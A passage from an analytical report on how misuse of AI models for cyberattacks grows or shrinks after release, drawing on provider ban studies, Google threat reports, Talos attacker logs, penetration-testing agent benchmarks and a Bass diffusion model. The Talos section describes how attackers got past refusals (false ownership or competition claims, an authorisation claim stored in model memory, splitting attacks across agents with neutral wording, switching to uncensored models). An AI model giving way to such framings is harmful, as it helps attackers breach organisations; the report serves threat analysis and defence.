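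Some apparent attacks also turn out to be research. In August 2025, ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their own prototype. Without that explanation, it would have been counted among the fastest cases on record.

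### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest set of evidence on growth after first use comes from Guru and colleagues' study of a year's worth of banned accounts. Anthropic's automated systems and investigators found the accounts. For each one, the analysts summarized what the user had done and listed the techniques involved, which gave a total of 13,873 observations.

They then scored each account from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the user posed, including clear malicious intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how far the model could enable the harm, with higher scores for interfaces that allow automation, such as Claude Code. The remaining 30 were for actual or potential consequences. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and tools.

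The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, users shifted somewhat towards work inside networks they had already entered. Requests related to finding user accounts on a compromised system increased by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%.

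Using Claude to move from one compromised machine to another was still uncommon over the year as a whole. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) did so, compared with 560 that used it to develop malware. But those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk. The number of techniques an account used was a poor sign of its risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more.

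The rise in risk scores looks large compared with these modest changes in technique. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. One possible explanation for the rise is that many accounts were just below the medium-risk threshold, so a small increase in their scores moved them over it.

Better detection could also have raised the higher-risk share of bans. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year, and a provider catches 20% of both groups in the first half. It bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If a new detector catches 50% of the higher-risk accounts in the second half, and still 20% of the low-risk ones, the provider bans 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, although users' behavior hasn't changed.

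Better detection could explain the whole rise only if detection of the riskier accounts had improved about two and a half times as much as detection of the others. That would be a big improvement in six months, so some of the increase is probably real. Leaving out accounts with too little detail to classify may also have contributed to the rise. If investigators wrote fuller summaries of serious cases in the second half, more of those cases would have entered the sample.

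The scoring method could also have had an effect, because it gives more points for agentic tools, so scores would rise if users simply moved from the chat window to Claude Code. This may not matter much, as Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of the different interfaces, and 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues conclude that both the number of threat actors and the risk they pose are growing. The increase from 33.5% to 56.1% cannot establish this, because these percentages are shares of the accounts that Anthropic caught, and one person may have several accounts.

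The increase also doesn't describe one fixed model, because Anthropic released several generations of Claude over the year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. If 30% of an older model's misusers and 60% of a newer model's were medium risk or higher, and neither share changed, the combined share would still rise from 33% to 56% as the newer model's part of the accounts grew from 10% to 87%. The study therefore supports the view that misuse of Claude became more serious overall, but not that misuse of any particular version did.

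### Google's reports, from experiments to automated exploits

Google's threat researchers have reported on AI misuse every few months since the start of 2026, using evidence from Gemini accounts and from investigations of break-ins. The February edition of their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025, when state groups were regularly using Gemini to study targets, fix code and write phishing messages. One Chinese group consulted it several days a week. None of the groups had achieved a capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

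Attackers were still testing agents in that period, and Google had seen no evidence that they were using autonomous agents in real operations. APT31, a Chinese state group, posed as a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a tool that lets a model run hacking programs, and asked Gemini to analyse test results for specific American targets. A new type of malware, HONESTCUE, used Gemini to write part of its own code while it was running. But all the samples had come from one uploader, and Google thought that one person or a small group had made them and was still testing the idea.

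By May, a suspected Chinese group had used Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined it with a memory system that recorded findings about the target, and with Strix, a set of agents that look for flaws and verify them. Between two consecutive reports, Hexstrike had gone from a trial by one group to real use, possibly by a different group. Meanwhile, North Korea's APT45 was sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

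Google's September report covered the second quarter of 2026. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The criminal used only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, and written instructions and playbooks for the agents. The agents stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours. They fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's network.

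Even then, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. One suspected Chinese group had used Gemini to try to build a system for the early stages of a break-in, but had not succeeded when Google disabled its accounts.

That changed in the November report, which describes a system Google calls exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that investigators found it on a server its operators had left exposed. The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It was connected to several models, including some that ran on the operators' own machines.

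The server also held stolen data, and the victims were mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. A comment in Russian told the user to enter access keys in the configuration file and "not in the chat". This sounds like an AI assistant addressing the person it was helping, so AI may have built parts of the system as well as running it.

It is less certain how much of the attack ran without people. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an intrusion with no human involved at any stage. Google's statement, which Otto quotes, covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The operators had separate scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, and it is unclear whether these also ran unattended.

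Other attackers used agents for individual steps. One used a free framework called CAIRN during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation. Another used a customised version of PentAGI, a similar tool, to look for security flaws at many organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Both tools leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

Google believes that attackers may find it more efficient to apply models to patched flaws than to search for unknown ones, because a patch limits the code the model has to examine. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. After the PHP2Shell patch in October, by contrast, hundreds of supposed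 exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

The reports describe a clear progression over about a year, but they are less useful for measuring its speed. They cover selected cases and do not count all the attackers Google was watching. Exploit_agent was discovered because its operators were careless, and it may have been running before September. The attackers also had better models at the end of the year than at the beginning. Google counted 22 newly exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and eight per month in 2025, but these figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

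### What attackers typed

Researchers at Cisco's Talos unit saw attackers' use of AI more closely than provider records and investigations usually allow. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a log of prompts on the user's machine, and Talos collected these logs and related files from attackers who had left them exposed. Some were using AI to write malicious software, some to expand criminal operations, and some to search for flaws, which was occasionally legitimate work.

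One novice got the model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying he was testing the defences of his home network. He then asked for help connecting Android televisions and appeared to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model began to object, but by then he had a working tool. He still needed the model for every repair, so he had to get past its objections each time something broke.

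A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public exploit code for React2Shell, a known flaw in software used to build websites, into a system for stealing passwords and keys. He gave it a list of 9,180 possible targets and collected files from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Another user had AI build a password-guessing tool, which tried around 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked.

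More skilled users made refusals less likely. The operators of a system called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen agents, gave none of them the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused. The system broke into several organisations, mainly in South-East Asia, and could go from initial research to lasting access without human involvement.

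Very few attackers needed such elaborate methods to get past the models' safety rules. Often they only had to say that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition. One operator wrote a claim of authorisation into the model's permanent memory so he would not have to repeat it. Another, who was attacking small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, met repeated refusals and switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

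Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI, but Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk scores. However, a risk score reflects what a user tried to do, how much the model could help and what harm might follow, while Talos could often see whether the result worked. For example, a novice can ask for something very dangerous and receive code that fails.

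The logs are the best evidence of how people with different skills use similar tools, but they come only from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so they exclude experts who delete theirs. The number of logs found also depends partly on how hard researchers looked, so the cases cannot establish Talos's claim that attackers' use of AI is "exploding".

### Separating one model from the next

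To measure how misuse of a single model version grows, a provider would have to count the threat actors using that version in each month after its release. Totals for all versions can be misleading, as in this invented example of a provider that releases model A in January and model B in April.

| Month | Threat actors using model A | Threat actors using model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | – | 10 |
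| February | 20 | – | 20 |
| March | 30 | – | 30 |
| April | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| May | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| June | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The total rises by ten every month, although misuse of model A peaks in March and is back at its starting level by June. Comparing the models at the same age shows something else that the total conceals: model B had 50 misusers in its third month and model A had 30. (In practice some people would use both models, and the total would have to count them once.)

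The provider would also have to group accounts that belong to the same person or group, since an attacker with 50 stolen keys could otherwise look like 50 attackers. It would have to run the same detector over the old and new logs, or an improvement in detection would again look like growth. By recording what each threat actor did, the provider could tell whether misuse was growing because more threat actors were using the model or because each was doing more with it.

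Companies that run hosted models could already do much of this because they know which version answers each request. For open-weight models, researchers could count malware samples that contain the name of the model they use, as PROMPTSPY does with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but those counts would miss everyone who uses a model only to prepare an attack. Anthropic's study, Google's reports and Talos's logs do not include counts by version and month since release, and no provider is known to publish them regularly.

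## Why misuse of an unchanged model can grow or shrink

Misuse is not counted regularly for each model version, so an estimate of how misuse of one model will change has to start from the causes. Misuse can change because more or fewer threat actors use the model, or because each of them achieves more or less with it. Most experiments measure only what a user can achieve, usually as the share of practice targets that an AI agent breaks into. A higher share makes the model more attractive to attackers, but it does not show that more of them have adopted it.

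### Scaffolding and instructions

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed at GPT-5.2 and improved the software around it in steps. They began with a basic agent that could run commands and react to the output. Then they added structured access to 38 security tools, a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack is and drops unpromising ones, and a memory that keeps passwords and other findings outside the conversation. They ran tests on 104 web challenges from the company XBOW, 13 practice machines and a simulated company network of five computers.

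| Agent running GPT-5.2 | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Networked computers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the web challenges, which typically take one to three steps. On the network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, tools alone made no difference, and all the improvement came from planning and memory.

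The size of the gain depends heavily on which agent the system is compared with. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with no special security features, on the same web challenges. With GPT-5.2 it solved 79.8% of them, so the full system leads Codex by about 5 points, compared with 31 over the basic agent. With the older GPT-5, a specialised system called MAPTA led Codex by 9.6 points (76.9% to 67.3%). These comparisons are rough because Dhakal and colleagues used published scores for the specialised systems and had to repair about 40 of the challenges. Still, an attacker who uses a good coding agent seems to already have most of the benefit of scaffolding on short web attacks.

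Scaffolding can also correct a model's mistakes. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a system that succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%), but in only 38 (54%) after its developers removed two components. One of the two components corrects faulty commands. In the tests, the agent called modules of the Metasploit attack toolkit 53 times. Sixteen of those calls were hallucinated, and the component corrected ten of them.

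Better models make fewer such mistakes, so they need less help from scaffolding. Deng and colleagues found that five older hacking systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst systems was therefore much smaller relative to their scores with GPT-5. *Cochise* (2026) reports that researchers gradually replaced complex scaffolding with simpler versions and stronger models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers ordinary programming, the choice among three general-purpose scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, although it could double the number of tokens a model used per solved task. New scaffolding is therefore likely to add most to the misuse of small, cheap or old models.

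Written instructions are less reliable. When Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex a detailed security prompt, the number of challenges it solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 81 to 68, and the cost rose. With a prompt that replaced its standard instructions, it solved 75. Both prompts were general. An experiment with a small computing budget found that instructions that respond to a particular failure can work much better.

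### More computation

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model by spending less than $36 on eight hours' use of one high-end AI chip. The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, initially solved 58% of a set of challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The best method, in which the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again, raised its success rate to above 80%. Repeating the attempt or allowing more steps also brought large gains. The attacker needed no expert advice or stronger model, because it is clear whether an attempt at a hacking challenge has worked.

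Repeated attempts help less as the remaining challenges get harder. In the Codex runs, GPT-5 solved 67.3% of the web challenges in an average attempt and 77.9% in at least one of two. If every attempt at every challenge had an independent 67.3% chance of success, two attempts would have solved 1 − 0.327², or 89%. The actual figure was lower because the model often failed the same challenge twice.

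An unchanged model also does better when it can work longer on each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its short cyber tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens the model could use. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks, one against a company network and one against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computation brought roughly the same further progress, and progress did not level off. An attacker can therefore keep improving results, but must spend steeply more on computation for each further gain.

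An old model may have less room to improve in this way. In later AISI tests that The Decoder describes, newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

### Altered copies of open weights

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The result is technically a different model, but its misuse still results from the original release. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 33 of its own successful attempts, after which it did better on challenges it had not seen. Too much of this training made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from trying repeatedly.

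Fine-tuning can make a weak model considerably better without making it good. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-14B for hacking and raised its first-try score on university competition challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. That is almost four times as high, but the model still failed more than nine challenges in ten.

Other copies are altered to remove the model's refusals. If the original seldom refuses, as seems common among recent open-weight models, such a copy mainly saves its users some inconvenience. The safeguards of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did little to hinder AISI's testers, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing.

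Some sellers offer a complete system for private use. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private infrastructure.

### Falling prices

The cost of using AI for cyber tasks can fall quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared costs on tasks that two models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These were presumably among the easier tasks, and the comparison doesn't show how the price of a single model changes. That price can fall when companies compete to host the model's open weights, or when criminals resell stolen access at a discount.

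Price matters most to attackers who try many targets and succeed rarely. The French-speaking operator in the Talos logs got files from 54 of 9,180 targets. If each target had cost as much as one of AISI's test tasks, he would have paid about $2,100 per success at the Opus price and $48 at the DeepSeek price. Many ordinary websites hold nothing worth $2,100 to a thief, but the difference would matter little to a state group that wants the files of one particular ministry.

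### HexStrike AI

A shared tool can increase misuse of several models at once. HexStrike AI, a free program by the security researcher Muhammad Osama, connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 existing security tools. An operator makes a broad request, such as testing a product for weaknesses. The model selects the tools, HexStrike runs them, and the model uses the results to select the next step. HexStrike can also retry steps that fail. Osama told iTnews (*Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*) that he wanted to give defenders and authorised testers the speed that attackers were beginning to get from automation.

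Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates HexStrike's GitHub page to 10 July 2025. By 14 August, only 76 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, it. On 26 August, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic and remote access. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that within 12 hours forum members were discussing how to use HexStrike against vulnerable devices. One claimed to have broken in with it, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable devices for sale.

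This interest came within 12 hours of the Citrix disclosure. Check Point Research describes it as coming within hours of HexStrike's release, but the project had already been on GitHub for almost seven weeks. A new flaw can evidently make an existing tool more attractive overnight, with no change to the tool or the models behind it.

The early evidence of actual attacks with HexStrike was weak. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious Citrix flaw when the company disclosed it, so later break-ins did not require HexStrike. The claim that the tool cut the work from days to under ten minutes came from the attackers. iTnews tried HexStrike with Claude, but only to gather information about websites.

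Google's reports gave better evidence, describing a trial of HexStrike in late 2025 and its use in real attacks by May 2026. Forum interest therefore followed the release by about seven weeks at most, and a well-documented attack followed it by up to ten months. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* reported more than 1,800 GitHub stars for the project in early September 2025. By January 2026 it had 6,161 stars, and other users had made 1,390 copies of it on GitHub. Many of the people who starred or copied it must have been researchers or merely curious.

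Osama kept some parts of the HexStrike toolset private for fear of helping attackers, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 essay on how defenders learn about AI misuse. That may have limited what attackers gained, but nobody has published a test comparing the same model with and without HexStrike.

### Safeguards, bans and withdrawal

The provider of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards for every user at once. How much this reduces misuse depends on how long attackers take to find a workaround and how long it lasts, both of which vary widely. Forum members in late 2024 expected a workaround to last from a few days to a week, while several of the attackers in the Talos logs met few refusals at all. No provider is known to have published the number of threat actors using a model before and after such a change.

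Stricter safeguards can also drive attackers to less restricted models, as happened with one operator in those logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if safeguards become too restrictive, if open-weight models offer similar value for money, or if most attacks do not need the best models. Misuse of the hosted model would then fall by more than total misuse.

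Bans have a similar limit, because a banned attacker can return with a new account or a stolen key. Suppose 100 threat actors are using a model, and the provider bans 40 of them in a month. If 30 return, the provider can truthfully report 40 bans, but the number of threat actors using the model has fallen by only ten. Even a temporary ban may interrupt an attack in progress, and the logs may help identify victims. There are no good public figures on how many banned attackers return.

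Withdrawing a hosted model is the surest way to reduce its misuse. Once the provider shuts it down everywhere, nobody can use it unless the weights have leaked. Malware that calls one particular model, as PROMPTSPY does, stops working until its operators change it. But providers usually withdraw a model when they have a better one, and attackers can try to use that instead.

### Patched targets and better detection

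System owners can reduce what attackers gain from any model by patching. *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws* (Toulas, 2025) reports that the number of devices vulnerable to the most serious Citrix flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in a week, which would have left an attacker who arrived a week late with about 71% fewer targets. However, patching does not remove intruders who are already inside, and it shortens individual campaigns more than it reduces long-term misuse of the model.

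Detection weakens one of the main advantages of AI agents, their ability to keep trying. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copied program, and those that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker can retry freely only against targets that can be reset.

Detection can greatly reduce what an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking in on each attempt and makes up to five attempts. Without detection, it succeeds 1 − 0.8⁵ of the time, or 67%. If the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and block the attacker at once, its chance falls to 33%. In that case, extra computation helps much less than it would in laboratory tests such as AISI's, where the simulated networks have no active defenders and agents face no penalty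 for setting off alerts.

According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a collection of notes, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers current AI attacks noticeable where monitoring is effective. The Centre does not consider detection a permanent obstacle to attackers, and many organisations lack effective monitoring.

### Replacement by newer models

Most hacking tools let the operator choose the model, so switching to a better one can be as easy as changing a setting. When Dhakal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in Codex, the average score rose from 67.3% to 79.8%, and with GPT-5.5 it reached 92.3%. The 25-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was more than twice MAPTA's lead over Codex with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had a larger spending limit, but it still solved 89 of the 104 challenges within GPT-5's limit.

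Attackers with easy targets may have no reason to switch to a newer model if the older one is cheaper. GPT-5 costs about $0.40 per solved challenge and GPT-5.5 about $0.72, calculated by dividing the average cost of a full run by the number of challenges solved.

Attackers may also replace a hosted model with an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long they have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

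The gap may not stay that short. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3, which overtook GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. The gap covers only the time until a comparable model becomes available, and attackers may take much longer to adopt it.

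When threat actors switch from one model to another, misuse of the first can end while total misuse grows. Suppose 60 threat actors are using hosted model A in June, and a developer releases open-weight model B, with similar abilities, in July. By December, 35 of them have moved to B and five have stopped using AI for attacks. B has also attracted 50 people who avoided A because its provider kept logs, so 20 threat actors now use A and 85 use B. In January the provider withdraws A. Fifteen of its remaining users move to B, and the other five stop using AI for attacks. Misuse of A has ended, but the total number of threat actors using either model has risen from 60 to 100.

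### Hosted and open-weight models compared

Several of these forces work differently once the weights are public.

| Force | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding and instructions | Raise misuse, but the provider can see the requests | Raise misuse, often with no outside record |
| More computation | Limited by money, account limits and the supply of stolen keys | Limited by money and hardware |
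| Fine-tuned or unrestricted copies | Possible only as far as the provider allows | Open to anyone with the skill and hardware |
| Falling prices | The provider sets the price, though criminals may resell access for less | Competing hosts and cheaper hardware lower the cost |
| Shared tools | Spread freely, but the provider can look for their traffic | Spread freely and keep working on private machines |
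| Updated safeguards | Apply to all users at once | Do not affect copies already downloaded |
| Account bans | Remove access until the user finds another account | Work only where a company hosts the model |
| Withdrawal | Ends use unless the weights have leaked | Stops new official downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Patched targets | Reduce the gain from known flaws | Same effect |
| Better detection | Victims can block attacks, and the provider can search its logs | Victims can block attacks, but there may be no logs to search |
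| Newer models | Draw users away, and often lead the provider to retire the old model | Draw users away, but they can keep the old model |

A fall in misuse of an open-weight model is therefore easier to reverse. An attacker who has moved to a better hosted model can return to the old weights after a ban or a price rise. If someone has published better scaffolding in the meantime, the same weights may be more useful than before.

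## A mathematical model of misuse over time

Marketing researchers have a standard equation, published by Frank Bass in 1969, for how a new product spreads among potential buyers. It separates people who adopt a product on their own initiative from people who copy earlier adopters. The same equation can describe how a released AI model spreads among threat actors, if its numbers come from evidence about attackers. Much of that evidence is missing, so for now the equation is more useful for showing what follows from a set of assumptions than for predicting a total.

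### Adoption from outside information alone

Suppose that m threat actors will eventually adopt a released AI model. This number is the adoption ceiling. F(t) is the share of them that have adopted it t months after release, so the number of adopters is m · F(t). Suppose also that attackers learn about the AI model only from outside sources, such as the developer's announcement, the news and published security research. Each attacker who has not yet adopted it then does so at the same monthly rate p, whatever the others do:

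dF/dt = p(1 − F), which gives F(t) = 1 − e^(−pt)

Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, call this the broadcasting model. Adoption is fastest on the day of release, then slows as fewer potential adopters remain. With a ceiling of 1,000 attackers and p = 0.01 a month, about 10 adopt in the first month and 113 in the first year.

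### Adding imitation

Attackers also learn from each other. They read a forum post, buy a tool from someone who has already made the AI model work, or copy files from an exposed server. If this influence grows in proportion to the share who have adopted, the equation gains one term:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

This is the Bass equation. The first bracket is the monthly rate at which each remaining attacker adopts. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.30, this rate is 1% at release, 16% when half of attackers have adopted, and close to 31% when nearly all have.

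To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrate from release, when F = 0. The result is ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t, and rearranging it gives:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, this curve is S-shaped. The product (p + qF)(1 − F) is greatest at F = (q − p)/2q, which is a little under half. Adoption reaches that share, and is therefore fastest, at:

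t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is no larger than p, adoption is fastest at release, as it is without imitation.

For attackers, p mostly describes groups that test new AI models themselves. The imitation rate q covers guides, shared prompts, resold access and ready-made tools. The ceiling m leaves out attackers who would never use the AI model because their existing methods are good enough. Hughes and colleagues suggest that criminals may copy early successes from one kind of crime to another instead of exploring everything the technology can do, which would leave adoption incomplete. So m could be far below the total number of threat actors.

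### A worked example

This example uses invented values of m = 1,000, p = 0.01 a month and q = 0.30 a month. In *Hybrid Galam-Bass Model for Technology Innovation*, Rotundo, Cerqueti and colleagues (2025) use 0.3 for imitation and 0.02 for independent adoption in their simulations, and consider 0.3 realistic for innovations in general. But studies of consumer products usually measure time in years, so 0.30 a month is fast by their standards. Suppose also that each adopter attempts four attacks a month and that either 2% or 3% of attempts succeed.

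| Month | Adopters, outside information only | Adopters, with imitation | Successes that month at 2% | Successes that month at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 47 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 58 | 149 | 12 | 18 |
| 12 | 113 | 565 | 45 | 68 |
| 24 | 213 | 982 | 79 | 118 |

Imitation makes little difference to the number of attackers using the AI model in the first three months, but increases it fivefold after a year. Adoption is fastest at about 11 months (ln(30)/0.31), when about 80 attackers start using the model each month.

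If better tools raise the success rate from 2% to 3% by month 12, 68 attacks succeed that month instead of 45, even with no new attackers. Both figures include attacks that would have succeeded with other tools, so they are not yet an estimate of the harm the AI model adds.

### Attackers who stop

The Bass equation counts everyone who has ever adopted, whereas prevalence falls when attackers stop using the AI model. If active users stop at a monthly rate x, their number A follows:

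dA/dt = m · dF/dt − xA

With x = 0.10, attackers use the AI model for ten months on average. The example then has about 42 active users at month 3 and 390 at month 12. The number peaks at about 470 in month 16 and falls to 310 by month 24. The cumulative total keeps rising, from 565 at month 12 to 982 at month 24. A provider that published only the cumulative number of misusers it had identified would report growth throughout the second year, even though active misuse fell after month 16.

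This version assumes that nobody who stops ever returns, and that people keep imitating those who have stopped, for instance through guides they left behind. Vitanov and Ausloos give an equation with the opposite assumptions, in which only current users influence others and those who stop can adopt again. With the same rates, the number of active users does not fall towards zero. It levels off where new and returning adopters balance departures, which happens when a share a of the potential users is active:

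(0.01 + 0.30a)(1 − a) = 0.10a, so a ≈ 0.68

That is about 680 active users indefinitely, compared with 310 after two years and still falling. The number of banned or discouraged attackers who come back is therefore one of the most important unknowns in any long forecast.

### Groups that adopt at different speeds

A single p and q for all threat actors is hard to defend, since state agencies and novices differ so much. The equation can be written separately for each group i:

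dFᵢ/dt = (pᵢ + sum over j of qᵢⱼFⱼ)(1 − Fᵢ)

Here qᵢⱼ is the influence of adopters in group j on group i. In the simplest case, attackers learn only from their own group. The table below, again with invented numbers, divides the same 1,000 potential adopters into three such groups.

| Group | m | p | q | Adopters, month 3 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled teams | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 29 | 83 | 98 |
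| Established criminals | 400 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 19 | 226 | 393 |
| Novices | 500 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 2 | 24 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 50 | 333 | 681 |

The total after three months is almost the same as for the single population (50 and 47), but after a year it is 333 instead of 565.

The mix of users also changes. Skilled teams make up 58% of adopters at month 3 and 14% at month 24. If 5% of their attempts succeed, compared with 1% of everyone else's, and every adopter makes the same number of attempts, the average success rate falls from 3.3% to 1.6% even though no adopter has become less successful. An analyst who saw only the average might wrongly attribute the fall to better defences.

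### Why early counts do not reveal the ceiling

Another example has a ceiling five times as high as the original example's, an independent rate a fifth as large, and slightly weaker imitation.

| Month | Adopters if m = 1,000, p = 0.01, q = 0.30 | Adopters if m = 5,000, p = 0.002, q = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 47 |
| 6 | 149 | 152 |
| 9 | 330 | 382 |
| 12 | 565 | 840 |
| 24 | 982 | 4,300 |

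For six months, nobody could tell these two futures apart by counting attackers. While few have adopted, the number of adopters N grows approximately as:

dN/dt ≈ pm + (q − p)N

The product pm is 10 a month in both cases, and q − p is 0.29 in one and 0.278 in the other. The ceiling m has a separate effect only once growth begins to slow, because that is when attackers start to run out of others to influence. The lag before first use doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If each attacker adopts at random, the average wait for the first adoption is 1/(pm), or about three days in both cases.

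*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias et al., 2020) proves that a better statistical method would not remove this difficulty. No unbiased estimate of the ceiling (one whose errors average out to zero) can be accurate until the number of observed adopters is on the order of m^(2/3). For a product that spreads almost entirely by imitation, reaching that number takes at least two thirds of the time until adoption is fastest. In the example with m = 1,000, m^(2/3) is 100 adopters, a number reached sooner, in month 5, because independent adoption gives the spread a start.

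Reaching that number makes only a rough estimate possible. Suppose an analyst already knows q, the initial rate of independent adoption, and the exact date of every adoption. For a true ceiling of 1,000, the formula of Baek and colleagues implies that the typical error of the best unbiased estimate is about five times the ceiling at month 3, 84% of it at month 6, 21% at month 9 and 7% at month 12. By the time the estimate is good, more than half of the eventual adopters are already using the AI model.

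Real data show much the same pattern. Baek and colleagues fitted the Bass equation to Amazon products, using reviews as a proxy for purchases, and the errors in the estimated ceiling shrank with more data roughly as their formula predicts. They also tested a related epidemic equation on American flu seasons. About half of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak were wrong about the peak's size by more than 50%. When they supplied the true population size, almost 90% of the forecasts were within 50% of the actual peak.

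Hidden misuse adds another difficulty, because investigators cannot tell from the shape of the curve how much they are missing. If they detect a steady one in ten adopters, the counts in the first example become about 5 at month 3, 57 at month 12 and 98 at month 24. These counts fit a Bass curve perfectly, with a ceiling of 100. Baek and colleagues prove the equivalent result for epidemics in which doctors record only some infections.

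### What could bound the ceiling

The alternative is to take the ceiling from other evidence. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) fixes the ceiling at the total number of passenger cars and estimates only the speed of adoption. For AI misuse, the equivalent ceiling would be the number of active threat actors who could use the AI model and would gain from it.

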